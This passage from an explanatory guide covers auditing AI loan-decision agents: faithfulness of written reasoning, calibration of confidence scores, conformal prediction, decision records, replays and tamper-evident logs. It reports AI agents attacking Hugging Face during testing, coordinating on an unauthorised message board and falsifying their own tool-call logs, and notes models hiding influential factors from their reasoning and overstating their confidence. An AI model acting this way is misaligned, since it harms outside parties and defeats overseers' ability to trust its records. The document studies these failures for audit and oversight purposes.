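The type of task also matters. Li and colleagues cite Emmons and others, who distinguish chains of thought that rationalise an answer from those that help compute it. A model can copy a hinted answer without any working, so it can leave the hint out of its text and still give the same answer. But an agent might have to calculate the monthly instalment on 12,000 euros, add it to the applicant's other debts and compare the total with her income. If the model can't do all of this internally, it has to write down intermediate figures and use them to reach its decision.

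OpenAI reasons similarly in its caveat about Astra. It found no sign that the model hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

An auditor can test whether the agent relied on a figure in its written reasoning. If the reasoning says that debts take up 31% of income, she can change this to 52% and have the agent continue from there, many times. If it refuses as often as it did with the original figure, it probably didn't rely on that figure. Lanham and others ran similar tests on Claude models by cutting chains of thought short and adding mistakes to them. Young reports that the text's effect on the answer in these tests varied widely between tasks.

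However, a chain of thought can include a calculation that the agent really used and still omit the address, which the agent can act on without doing any arithmetic. The agent also needs little or no written working to refuse someone over two missed payments.

A person or model reading an agent's reasoning can also misjudge it, even when the text is complete. Li and colleagues used a jury of three OpenAI models to assess other models' analyses of security flaws in software. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For analyses by DeepSeek-14B, it gave the correct label 42% of the time, whereas always choosing the most common label would have been correct 53% of the time. Across analyses by three models, it identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. If a bank uses a language model to screen thousands of chains of thought, the auditor should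 ask how many known errors it detects.

### Admissions, silences and mismatches

If the agent's written reasoning includes "the applicant lives in a high-risk district", the auditor has a strong lead. The model wrote this before deciding, but it might have made the same decision without it. She should rerun the application with other addresses and check whether similar remarks appear in other refusals. An admission the agent makes only when asked afterwards for its reasons is weaker evidence, especially if her question suggested it.

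If the address is missing from the working, that is much weaker evidence, and its value depends on how often the address would appear there if it mattered. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the address influenced the refusal, and that the working would include the address in 40% of the cases it influenced and in no others. Of 100 such refusals, the address would have influenced 20, and it would be missing from the working in 12 of those and in all of the other 80. An auditor who finds no mention of it should therefore still put the chance at 12 in 92, or 13%. If the address appeared in the working in 90% of the cases it influenced, the chance would fall to about 2%. The 40% and 90% rates are close to the lowest and highest in Young's test of 12 models, but he used planted hints in quiz questions, and the rate for addresses in loan applications could be quite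 different.

A mismatch between the agent's words and its logged actions is the easiest kind to interpret. Suppose the agent writes in its working that the credit file confirms two missed payments, but the log shows that the credit-file tool returned an error. Once the auditor has ruled out a gap in the log, she knows the statement is false, because the software around the model recorded the error independently of what the model wrote. To find out whether the refusal was wrong, she still has to obtain the real file and rerun the case. If the log does show a successful call, she can conclude only that the agent received the file, since it may still have based its decision on the address.

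## What does a confidence score tell an auditor?

A refusal may still be a mistake even if the auditor establishes that two missed payments were the real reason for it. The bank's system may show a number beside each decision, such as "confidence: 0.9". The meaning of this number depends on how the software computes it and on what the bank counts as a right decision.

It's hard to define a right decision on a loan. An approval is right if the borrower repays, which the bank may not know for four years. Nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the bank can only check refusals against a substitute, such as the judgement of experienced loan officers who see the same file. The auditor should ask whether the score is supposed to predict repayment or the substitute.

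### Six numbers with one name

| Number | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Token probability | How likely the model was to write "refuse" at that point in the text |
| Stated percentage | What the model writes when someone asks how sure it is |
| Agreement | The share of repeated runs that give the same answer |
| Checker's score | A separate model's estimate that a step or decision is right |
| Action probability | How often a reinforcement-learning policy takes this action in this situation |
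| Value estimate | An estimate of the average return from here on |

Once the agent has written several lines of argument for a refusal, the token probability of "refuse" will be close to 1 even if the argument is bad. If the agent states its confidence as a percentage, the same model generated that text too, so an auditor should trust it no more than a stated reason.

*Don't Overthink It* (2026) uses agreement among repeated samples of an agent's next action as a confidence score. On the MiniHouse benchmark, steps with at least 75% agreement belonged to successful runs significantly more often than steps with less than 50%. But agreement only measures consistency. For example, an agent that is given the wrong person's credit file may still refuse the loan in all fifty reruns.

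A reinforcement learning agent may give a good action a low probability because another action is just as good. At a junction with two equally short routes, for example, it may turn left with probability 0.5. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that an agent's actions may vary only because several are equally good. A high probability can also be misleading. If simulated borrowers with a new address always defaulted during training, a lending agent may refuse such applicants with probability 0.99, even if real ones reliably repay.

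A value estimate is an average amount of reward. The 140 euros that the agent estimated for requesting a payslip could come from a 90% chance of gaining 900 euros and a 10% chance of losing 6,700, or from a certain gain of 140. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value estimates the probability of success, but only without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.95, a certain success on the twenty-first step is valued at 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. Even without discounting, somebody would still have to check the estimate against actual outcomes.

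### Comparing scores with results

A score is calibrated if, for every value *p*, a share *p* of the decisions with that score are right. To measure how far a score is from this, developers sort decisions into bins by score and compute the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

ECE = Σ (share of all decisions in the bin) × |share right in the bin − average score in the bin|

Suppose the auditor has 100 decisions with known results.

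| Score | Decisions | Right | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 |

The ECE is 0.06, all of it from overconfidence at 0.9.

The ECE can depend on how the decisions are grouped into bins. If 32 of the 40 decisions at 0.7 had been right, both gaps and the ECE would be 0.10. But a developer who put all 100 decisions in one bin would compare an average score of 0.82 with an accuracy of 0.80 and report an ECE of only 0.02. Small samples also bias the ECE upwards, as Lin and colleagues point out, so even a perfectly calibrated score usually has an ECE above zero.

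A score can be calibrated without helping an auditor choose which decisions to check. In the table, 76 of the 100 decisions are right, so if the bank gave every decision a score of 0.76, the ECE would be zero. Researchers therefore also report the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if every decision has the same score and 1 if every right decision has a higher score than every wrong one. The scores in the table have a small ECE, but their AUROC is only 0.57.

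The AUROC also depends on the method used to judge what was right. *Critic Experience Bank* (2026) scores each step of a web-browsing agent with a separate checker. In tests with GPT-5.4, the AUROC was 0.764 when fixed rules determined which steps were right and 0.667 when a language model did.

A confidence score can be well calibrated overall but too high for a subgroup. Suppose that 30 of the 40 applicants with a score of 0.7 are long-standing residents and 10 recently moved from abroad. The agent is right about 24 of the residents and 4 of the newcomers. That is 28 out of 40, or 70%, which matches the score, but the agent is right about only 40% of the newcomers. If the bank sends only decisions with a score below 0.6 to a loan officer, the officer will see none of these cases.

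The score also doesn't show why the agent made a decision. If people in some districts default more often, an agent that decides by address alone can have perfectly calibrated scores. A score of 0.9 would look the same whether the agent based it on the applicant's address or her payment history.

### An audit of fast decision models

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that writes no explanatory text. The user gives it a case and a question with a fixed set of answers, and it returns a probability for each answer in a single pass. Other companies released similar models with open weights within weeks. Delaunay (2026) audited five of these, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*

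The models also return a number labelled "confidence". In four of the five, it is

confidence = 1 − *H*(*p*) / ln *K*,

where *K* is the number of possible answers and *H*(*p*) = −Σ *p* ln *p* is the entropy, which is largest when all answers are equally probable. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the confidence is 0.632. The largest model, Clef-27B, uses a different formula, which would give 0.844 for the same probabilities. Both formulas describe how concentrated the probabilities are, so an auditor who reads 0.632 as a 63% chance of being right has misunderstood the number.

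Delaunay therefore used the highest answer probability to measure calibration instead. He tested the models on ordinary questions about whether one sentence follows from another, trick questions meant to mislead models that only compare words, and artificial emergency-room notes to sort by urgency. For comparison, he tested Gemma4-8B, an ordinary language model, and measured its confidence by either the probability of a single token or the percentages it stated.

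| Model | ECE, ordinary questions | ECE, trick questions | ECE, emergency notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B | 0.037 | 0.213 | 0.151 |
| Tev1-4B | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.108 |
| Nimble-9B | 0.024 | 0.087 | 0.090 |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 0.069 | 0.075 | 0.098 |
| Clef-27B | 0.049 | 0.032 | 0.091 |
| Gemma4-8B, token probability | 0.286 | 0.144 | 0.003 |
| Gemma4-8B, stated percentages | 0.045 | 0.378 | 0.136 |

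The smallest model was well calibrated on the ordinary questions, but on the trick questions it was right 66% of the time with an average confidence of 88%. A vendor's calibration figure may therefore be a poor guide to how reliable the scores are for a bank's unusual applicants. Delaunay reduced the calibration error on the trick questions from 0.213 to 0.042 by rescaling the probabilities, but the model still got a third of the answers wrong.

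The four larger decision models were better calibrated than Gemma on the trick questions, but Gemma's token probability was the best calibrated on the emergency notes. Clef-27B's calibration error of 0.091 on those notes is fairly harmless, because the model sorted every note correctly and its average probability of about 0.91 was therefore too cautious. An auditor should ask whether a calibration error comes from overconfidence or underconfidence.

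Asking two questions in one request could change the answers. The yes-or-no answer changed for 11.7% of the inputs with the smallest model, almost never with Tev1-4B, and for 16.9% with Clef-27B, so size alone doesn't prevent the problem. Adding an unrelated question, "Is the text written in English?", had little effect on the models tested with it. To reproduce a decision, the auditor therefore has to send the whole original request, including any other questions, in the same order.

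These models are fast enough to make attribution practical. On the faster ones, Delaunay could compute a SHAP explanation from 512 altered inputs in 1.3 to 3.2 seconds. To test the explanations, he instructed the models to treat a routine note as an emergency if it contained certain code words, and kept the cases in which they followed the instruction. When there was one code word, LIME, KernelSHAP and removing one word at a time all ranked it first. When any one of three code words was enough, KernelSHAP's top three words were always the code words. Code words made up only 57% of the top three for LIME and 64% for removing one word at a time.

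The results were less clear for the emergency notes. On the smallest model, 48% to 56% of the top-ranked words came from the medically relevant sentences, compared with about 33% for a random ranking. This doesn't prove the attributions were wrong, because the words that affect the model's output may not be the medically important ones. The notes were also artificial, and real files could be harder to explain.

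### Twenty steps

Small error rates add up over a run. If each of twenty steps has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, all twenty are right in only about 36% of runs (0.95²⁰).

If mistakes at different steps aren't independent, the share of runs with no mistakes could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. If the same 5% of runs go wrong at every step, perhaps because the agent misread the application at the start, 95% of runs are free of mistakes. But if every run has exactly one wrong step, equally likely to be any of the twenty, each step is still right 95% of the time and no run is free of mistakes. An auditor can't distinguish these cases from the calibration at each step. The probability that a whole run is free of mistakes is the product of the probabilities that each step is right *given that all earlier steps were right*.

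Lin and colleagues measured the difference in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent does chores. They counted a step as wrong if it took the agent further from its goal. For a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first twenty steps gave 49%, but 62% of runs had no wrong step up to that point. The multiplied figure was too low because the mistakes were concentrated in some of the runs.

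Multiplying an agent's own scores can also be too optimistic, because overconfidence compounds. When Lin and colleagues joined questions into chains of four, errors rose from 0.16–0.20 per question to 0.36–0.53 per chain. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) instead scores the whole run by its last, average or lowest step score. In one test of a standard agent, the calibration error was 0.306 using the last score, 0.286 using the average and 0.255 using the lowest.

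A run can also succeed if the agent repairs its mistake. In the ALFWorld runs with a wrong step, two small models recovered about 60% of the time, but only 8% to 10% of these runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues think the repairs used too many of the 50 steps allowed. Both models' average stated confidence in the first wrong step was above 0.84.

### Predicting the outcome of a run

The bank could avoid combining step scores by asking for one confidence estimate for the whole run. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. After each run, a second agent built on the same model reviewed the proposed code and estimated the probability that it was correct.

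| Model | Average estimate after the run | Actual success rate | AUROC before the run | AUROC after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Agents that had seen only the task and the existing code told successes from failures slightly better than agents that had seen the finished work. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code may have reassured the agents that reviewed it.

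Asking the reviewers to look for bugs reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For the GPT model, this lowered the estimates for good and bad code about equally, so it didn't help distinguish them. Claude's average estimate also fell during the runs, from 58% at the one-quarter point to 17% at the three-quarter point, but it fell nearly as much in failed runs as in successful ones.

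Newer models have the same problem. In August 2026, Lin and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 300 questions that each required several searches. It was right 72% of the time, but its confidence estimates were 25 percentage points too high early in the runs and 61 points too high late in them. The 61-point figure comes from only 13 estimates. Confidence estimates late in the runs were also too high for the three other combinations of model and task they tested.

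A single calibration figure can hide a shift from underconfidence to overconfidence during a task. The confidence of an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, was 17 points below its actual success rate at the first step and 32 points above it at the sixth. Recalibrating all its estimates together cut the overall error from 0.125 to 0.028 but hardly changed the late overconfidence. An auditor should therefore ask for separate calibration results for early and late steps.

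In ALFWorld, the number of steps so far predicted failure better than the agents' own estimates did, because failing runs tended to continue until the limit. The step count had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B, while the models' estimates scored 0.53 and 0.29. Llama's value is below 0.5, which means it tended to be more confident in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. The model's own estimates were the better predictor for Gemini's searches, whose runs were short and similar in length.

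*Last Step Matters* (2026) argues that early uncertainty can't predict failure in long runs, and reports the same trend with three ways of asking for confidence. But in its main experiments, the model rated its confidence that its current step would yield valuable information, and a step may well do that in a run that later fails.

Other methods learn from the outcomes of past runs. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent to match its confidence at each step to the eventual result. In ALFWorld, the ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the agent's success rate. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates confidence from stored past runs. In AppWorld, where failed runs show no obvious errors, its average AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses token probabilities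 from the whole run, since those from the last action alone may not reflect earlier problems.

These results are promising, but they come from simulators that show success or failure immediately. A bank may wait years to learn whether a four-year loan will be repaid, so it can't easily train or check such a score.

### A guarantee with conditions

*Conformal prediction* turns scores into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. Suppose the bank has 99 past applications with known right answers and wants a 90% guarantee. For each application, it looks up the probability the agent gave to the right answer, then sorts the 99 probabilities and takes the tenth lowest, say 0.35. For a new application, the set includes every answer to which the agent gives a probability of at least 0.35.

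If the agent gives 0.7 to "refuse" and 0.3 to "approve", only "refuse" stays in the set. If it gives 0.6 and 0.4, both stay and a loan officer decides. The set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 90% even if the agent's scores are badly calibrated, though poor scores make the set less informative.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all applications. Suppose the agent gives both possible answers for 50 of 100 applications. Those results can't be wrong, so all ten permitted errors may fall among the other 50, and the agent would then be wrong in 20% of the cases it decides alone. The guarantee also doesn't cover each subgroup separately, so the error rate for newcomers could again be much higher than average.

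The method needs *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the old and new cases must be equally likely (*Classification with Reject Option*, 2025, gives the formal definition). This can fail if the bank uses only repaid and defaulted loans as past cases, because the applicants it approved differ from those it refused. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that users adapt to earlier answers, information sources change, tools create feedback loops, and vendors update models.

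The assumption is even less likely to hold when an agent's decisions affect later cases. If the agent refuses people with high card use, applicants may start paying off their cards with borrowed money before they apply, so new cases no longer resemble the old ones. Within a run, the agent's choice at step 3 determines what it reads at step 4, so the bank can't treat steps as interchangeable. It can more safely treat whole runs on separate applications that way, as long as the agent and the applicants stay much the same.

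Some versions adjust the threshold as results arrive, but they would adjust slowly for four-year loans. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to debates between language models, warns that its guarantee holds for a debate round chosen in advance. Stopping as soon as the answer looks settled requires further corrections. Similarly, a bank can't rerun its agent until only one answer remains and still claim the 90% guarantee.

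### What people do with the number

Under the AI Act, a loan officer who oversees the agent should know when to overrule it. Displaying a confidence score might help, but experiments have had mixed results on how much people use it. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that displaying confidence levels significantly increased reliance on the AI, and the researchers judged that people were better at following it when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people answered questions together with AI systems, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

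People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated score. *Learning to Trust* (2026) had participants repeatedly predict from an AI's confidence whether its answer was right. They improved with practice even when the AI was overconfident, underconfident, or more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. But a loan officer who rarely finds out how decisions turned out has little chance to learn this correction.

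*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A bank that shows its officers a score beside a fluent paragraph of reasons could therefore make them more confident without helping them spot mistakes.

The auditor can check this by comparing how often officers overrule the agent at different scores in the bank's records. If they overrule 2% of its decisions at both 0.6 and 0.95, they are probably ignoring the score, but if they overrule many at 0.6 and almost none at 0.95, they are probably using it. She should then have someone review a random sample of the decisions at 0.95 without seeing the score.

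## What should be recorded so that a justification can be checked later?

An auditor can rerun the refused loan application, or compare the agent's stated reasoning with its tool calls, only if the bank kept the necessary data. By the time of the audit, the credit agency may have updated its file on the applicant, the bank may have rewritten the agent's instructions, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model. The bank therefore has to decide what to store before anyone questions a decision.

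### A record of one refusal

A *decision record* is the evidence stored about one decision so that another person can reconstruct and test it. The record for the loan that the agent refused in March could look like this.

| Field | Entry | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The application as it arrived at 09:14:02 on 3 March, with attachments | Whether the agent had the right data about the applicant |
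| Model | The name the bank requested and the exact version the vendor reported | Whether a rerun uses the same model |
| Instructions | The full text of version 14 | Whether a line in them favoured refusal |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, seed 48213 | Whether a rerun draws tokens in the same way |
| Retrieved documents | The passages of the lending policy that the agent read, as worded that day | Whether the agent used an outdated policy |
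| Tool calls | The customer number sent to the credit-file tool, and the complete file it returned | Whether the file was current and about the right person |
| Permissions | May read credit files and refuse loans of up to 15,000 euros | Whether the agent was allowed to decide |
| Rules in force | Lending policy, version 6 | Whether the decision followed the rules of that day |
| Human approvals | None required, none given | Whether anyone reviewed the refusal before the letter went out |
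| Output | The working, the decision and the letter | Whether the stated reasons fit the other entries |

The bank should record the temperature, which sets how strongly the random draw favours the most probable tokens. It should store the text of the policy passages, because a link would lead the auditor to the wording at the time of the audit. It should keep both the policy in force at the time of the decision and the passages the agent retrieved, since a difference between them would show that the agent used an old version.

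An explicit "none" under human approvals is better than an empty field, which could also mean that the logging failed. The list of tools available in March belongs under permissions, because an auditor can't fairly criticise the agent for not requesting a payslip if it had no way to request one.

### Events, statements and later analyses

Such a record contains three kinds of entries, which can prove different things. The software around the model logs *events*, such as a tool call and its result. The model produces *statements*, including the reasons it gives for its decisions. Developers and auditors later add *analyses*, such as SHAP values or reruns. All three can concern the same fact, such as missed payments.

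| Kind | Example | Source | Evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The credit-file tool returned a file with two missed payments | Software that runs the tools, 3 March, 09:14:07 | What the agent received |
| Statement | "I am refusing because of the missed payments" | Model, 3 March, 09:14:31 | What the model wrote |
| Analysis | Without the missed payments, the agent refused in 3 of 20 reruns | Bank's validator, 14 April | How the agent behaves under the tested conditions |

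A model's claims are easy to confuse with recorded events. If the bank's software copies the model's explanation into a field called "reason for decision", someone who reads the database a year later may take it for an established fact, when the entry shows only that the model wrote that explanation.

A draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists the possible components of a log entry: a timestamp, a source identifier, a code for the type of event, the data and a severity indicator. A bank can use the source identifier to distinguish the three kinds of record. For an analysis, it should also store the method, the name of the person who ran it and the settings, including the baseline for any SHAP values, because they are nearly useless to a later auditor without it.

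### Attaching evidence to each reason

Chaduvula and colleagues propose a *minimal explanation packet* containing the explanation (the *artefact*), the evidence and context linked to it, and *verification signals* that indicate how reliable it is. For a text classifier, these could be a SHAP chart, the text with the model's answer, and a measure of how much the SHAP ranking changes when the text changes slightly. For an airline agent, the artefact is an account that links the agent's reasoning to its actions. The evidence includes the customer's request, the tool results and any changes in the agent's memory. The verification signals are flags for problems in the run and the results of replaying it.

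Their experiments report flags from a language-model judge but no replays, so they don't test replay, the most demanding check in the packet. The design is still useful because it keeps an explanation together with its evidence.

In the loan case, the bank can split the letter and the agent's working into individual claims and link each one to an entry in the record. The working also mentions a payslip.

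| Claim | Linked entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She missed two card payments in the past year | Credit file returned at 09:14:07, with missed payments in June and October | Supported |
| The bank's policy counts missed payments from the past twelve months | Passage retrieved from policy version 6 | Supported |
| Her latest payslip confirms her income | No payslip in the application and no tool call for one | Contradicted, if the log is complete |
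| The missed payments led to the refusal | Reruns with and without them | Depends on the reruns |

"Supported" means only that a claim matches what the agent received, and the credit file could still be wrong. The auditor needs reruns to settle the claim about what led to the refusal, because that claim is about a cause.

A language model can split the text into claims and suggest links, but an ordinary program should check that each quoted passage occurs in the linked entry. The auditor should also look for events that no claim mentions. If the agent called a tool that rates postcodes, but neither the letter nor the working refers to the address, she can test whether the rating affected the decision.

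### Replaying the run

In a *replay*, the auditor runs the agent again from its recorded inputs, gives it the stored tool results instead of letting it call the live tools, and checks whether it refuses again. If the agent refuses in only 1 of 20 replays, either the refusal in March was an unlikely random outcome or the record is missing something that influenced it.

The recorded seed may not be enough to reproduce the original text. Some vendors don't let customers set one, and results can vary even when they do. Servers process several requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change a close choice between two tokens. The auditor should therefore compare refusal rates and not expect identical wording.

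A retired model is a more serious problem, because the bank can't test its successor instead. The bank can ask the vendor to preserve the old version, or at least run its own tests before the shutdown date. If it does neither, people can still read the record but can no longer test the reasons in it.

Stored tool results cover only the calls that the agent made in March. In a replay, it may request something else, such as a tax record, for which the bank has no stored answer. The auditor can supply a realistic document and note that she did so, or stop the run and count it as a separate outcome. If she dropped such runs, the refusal rate would describe only the runs that resembled the original. She also has to replace any tool that affects the outside world, so that the replays don't send the applicant more refusal letters.

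### Nineteen refusals in twenty

A *counterfactual rerun* starts from a saved state with one thing changed. The auditor restores the run as it was when the credit file arrived and replaces the two missed payments with payments made on time. She deletes everything the agent wrote after that point, including its notes on the missed payments. Each run needs a new seed, since twenty runs with the same seed might repeat one another. The results below are from an invented test.

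| Credit file | Refusals | Refusal rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| Without the missed payments | 3 of 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |

The difference is 80 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52 to 91 points. If the missed payments had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a million such tests (Fisher's exact test). Twenty runs of each kind are therefore enough to establish that the missed payments made this agent much more likely to refuse this applicant, but too few to tell whether the true difference is 60 points or 85.

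The bank would probably have approved the loan without the missed payments, but the auditor still can't be certain, because the agent refused it in three of those runs.

The letter may also be incomplete. If the auditor restores the missed payments, changes only the address and gets 8 refusals in 20, that is strong evidence that the address mattered too. An auditor who tests forty inputs this way needs a stricter significance threshold, because at the usual 5% level about two would seem to matter by chance even if none did.

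As with any baseline, the result also depends on what replaced the missed payments. These numbers don't show whether the credit file was correct, whether two missed payments are a good reason to refuse a loan, or how the agent treats other applicants.

### Detecting altered entries

All of this assumes that nobody changed the record between March and the audit. A bank can keep an *append-only* log, where software can add entries but can't change or delete them. If somebody finds a mistake, they add a correction and the original stays. But an administrator with enough access may be able to get around the restriction, so the bank also needs a way to detect changes.

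A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. In a *hash chain*, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new log entry and the previous fingerprint.

The principle also works with small numbers. The starting fingerprint is 1. To get each entry's fingerprint, we multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add the entry's content, divide by 97 and keep the remainder.

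| Entry | Content | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes the missed payments to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan in thousands of euros | 12 | 43 | 43 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 74 | 72 |
| Decision (1 = refused) | 1 | 64 | 2 |

The change to the second entry also alters the fingerprint of the third. If the bank gave the number 64 to an outside party in March, an auditor who recalculates the chain in April gets 2 and knows that something has changed. Without that outside copy, the bank could alter the entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. (This small function is easy to cheat. With no missed payments and 63 as the decision, the last fingerprint is 64 again. SHA-256 makes such tricks impractical.)

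An intact hash chain doesn't prove that the log's entries are true or that the log is complete. If a tool returned the wrong person's credit file, the software recorded that file and the hashes will still match. A call that the software never logged leaves no gap in the chain. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft on logging from the European standards body CEN, defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is more than a hash chain can provide.

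To check that the bank's log is complete, the auditor needs a second record that somebody else keeps. The credit agency probably stores a list of enquiries, and the vendor bills the bank for its model calls. If the agency has two enquiries about the applicant on the morning of 3 March and the bank's log has one, the log is missing an entry.

It also matters who writes the log. *The agents used better integrity primitives*, a post on the forum LessWrong, responds to an incident in which agents falsified some of their own records. It recommends that the software that carries out tool calls should sign each record with a key the agent can't access. The signed records should form a hash chain, and restarting the agent's environment should not delete its history. This is good advice as long as the agent can't replace the signing software.

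### What the records of OpenAI's agents could support

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three found in six days on OpenAI's premises and how far they trust their findings.

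The investigators' two main sources were a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of single runs, including the agents' raw chains of thought. By tracing messages to the agents that had written and read them, the investigators could establish that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could also reconstruct the order of the main events. They concluded from the agents' reasoning and messages that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

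To check one source against the other, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts lacked small parts, they put the share of activity they could see at a bit over 90%. Any auditor with two independent records can easily copy this method, but it can't rule out small omissions. If 1% of all messages came from runs missing from the dataset, a sample of 100 would contain none of them 37% of the time.

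The transcripts had start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate those, and they checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. A timestamp on each action would have made this work unnecessary.

More seriously, agents had deliberately falsified tool calls in over 7% of the transcripts, so that the command shown was not the one that had run. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They found no agent that had succeeded in deleting or editing logs afterwards, but they could not rule it out. Agents had gained administrator rights on a system that ran the message store by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until 20 July. A tool call in a log normally counts as an event, but if the agent can influence what the log contains, the tool call is only another statement by the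 agent.

The investigators also could not run the main model involved. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it even to its own researchers. Locking away a model that has attacked another company is understandable, but it meant that nobody could restore one of the model's saved states, change a detail and see whether it still joined the attack. The investigators' findings about its motives therefore rest on what it wrote and did. A company could instead keep such a model in an isolated environment where approved investigators can run it.

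The record was hard to read because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Wijk and colleagues therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. They estimate that they used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The model's analyses also tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The investigators corrected the errors they noticed and expect that others remain.

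Readers of the published report see less of the evidence than its authors did. The private version for OpenAI quoted over 100 raw passages from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty to be published, so the public version paraphrases others.

The LessWrong post correctly argues that nobody can prove that the transcripts are complete and unaltered. But audits seldom offer proof, and an estimate of "a bit over 90%" with a stated method is very useful. It strongly supports the claim that hundreds of agents took part, though it would only weakly support a claim that no agent did some particular thing.

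Good records also don't help until someone reviews them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI's monitoring tool didn't raise the alert that led the company to its own agents until 19 July. OpenAI acknowledged that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

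### Standards in draft

The recognised formats that a bank could follow for its logs are unfinished. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, was open for voting from November 2025 to February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final draft stage and that its European companion standard from CEN had just gone out for comment. *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, 2026), a project entry by the German standards body, still lists the European version of the international standard as a final draft. CEN plans to publish its own standard in May 2027, about six months before the AI Act's postponed rules for lending systems apply.

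The ISO/IEC text from the 2025 vote leaves many decisions about logging to the organisation that uses it. Which events to log depends on risk, and timestamps are only recommended. Logging must make it possible to connect related entries, but only where this is technically feasible and necessary to manage risk. Providers must explain in their technical documentation how they chose the events, how precise any timestamps are and what happens when the log runs out of memory. That documentation would be a good place for an auditor to start, because it should show which gaps in the log are deliberate.

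CEN defines traceability under the AI Act as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must be detailed enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A lending agent's logs could meet this definition without explaining why it refused a particular applicant. A bank that expects complaints should therefore record more than the definition implies.

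Many developers already collect technical data with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for it. Its basic unit is the *span*, a record of one operation with a start, an end and descriptive fields. Spans can contain other spans, so the loan run could be one span for the agent, containing spans for each model call and for the credit-file tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specifies how to describe agents in this format, but its status is "Development", so names and fields can still change.

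Greptime (2026), a database company, lists revisions to the conventions in five successive versions. One renamed the field for the model's provider, another added details of tool calls, and later ones added document retrieval and reasoning tokens. A bank should store the version of the conventions with each record, because a search for the new field name will miss decisions recorded under the old one. It should also check its sampling settings. Engineers often keep only a fraction of their spans because they mainly want to find slow or failing services, but an applicant who complains needs the record of her own case.

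### Privacy, retention and cost

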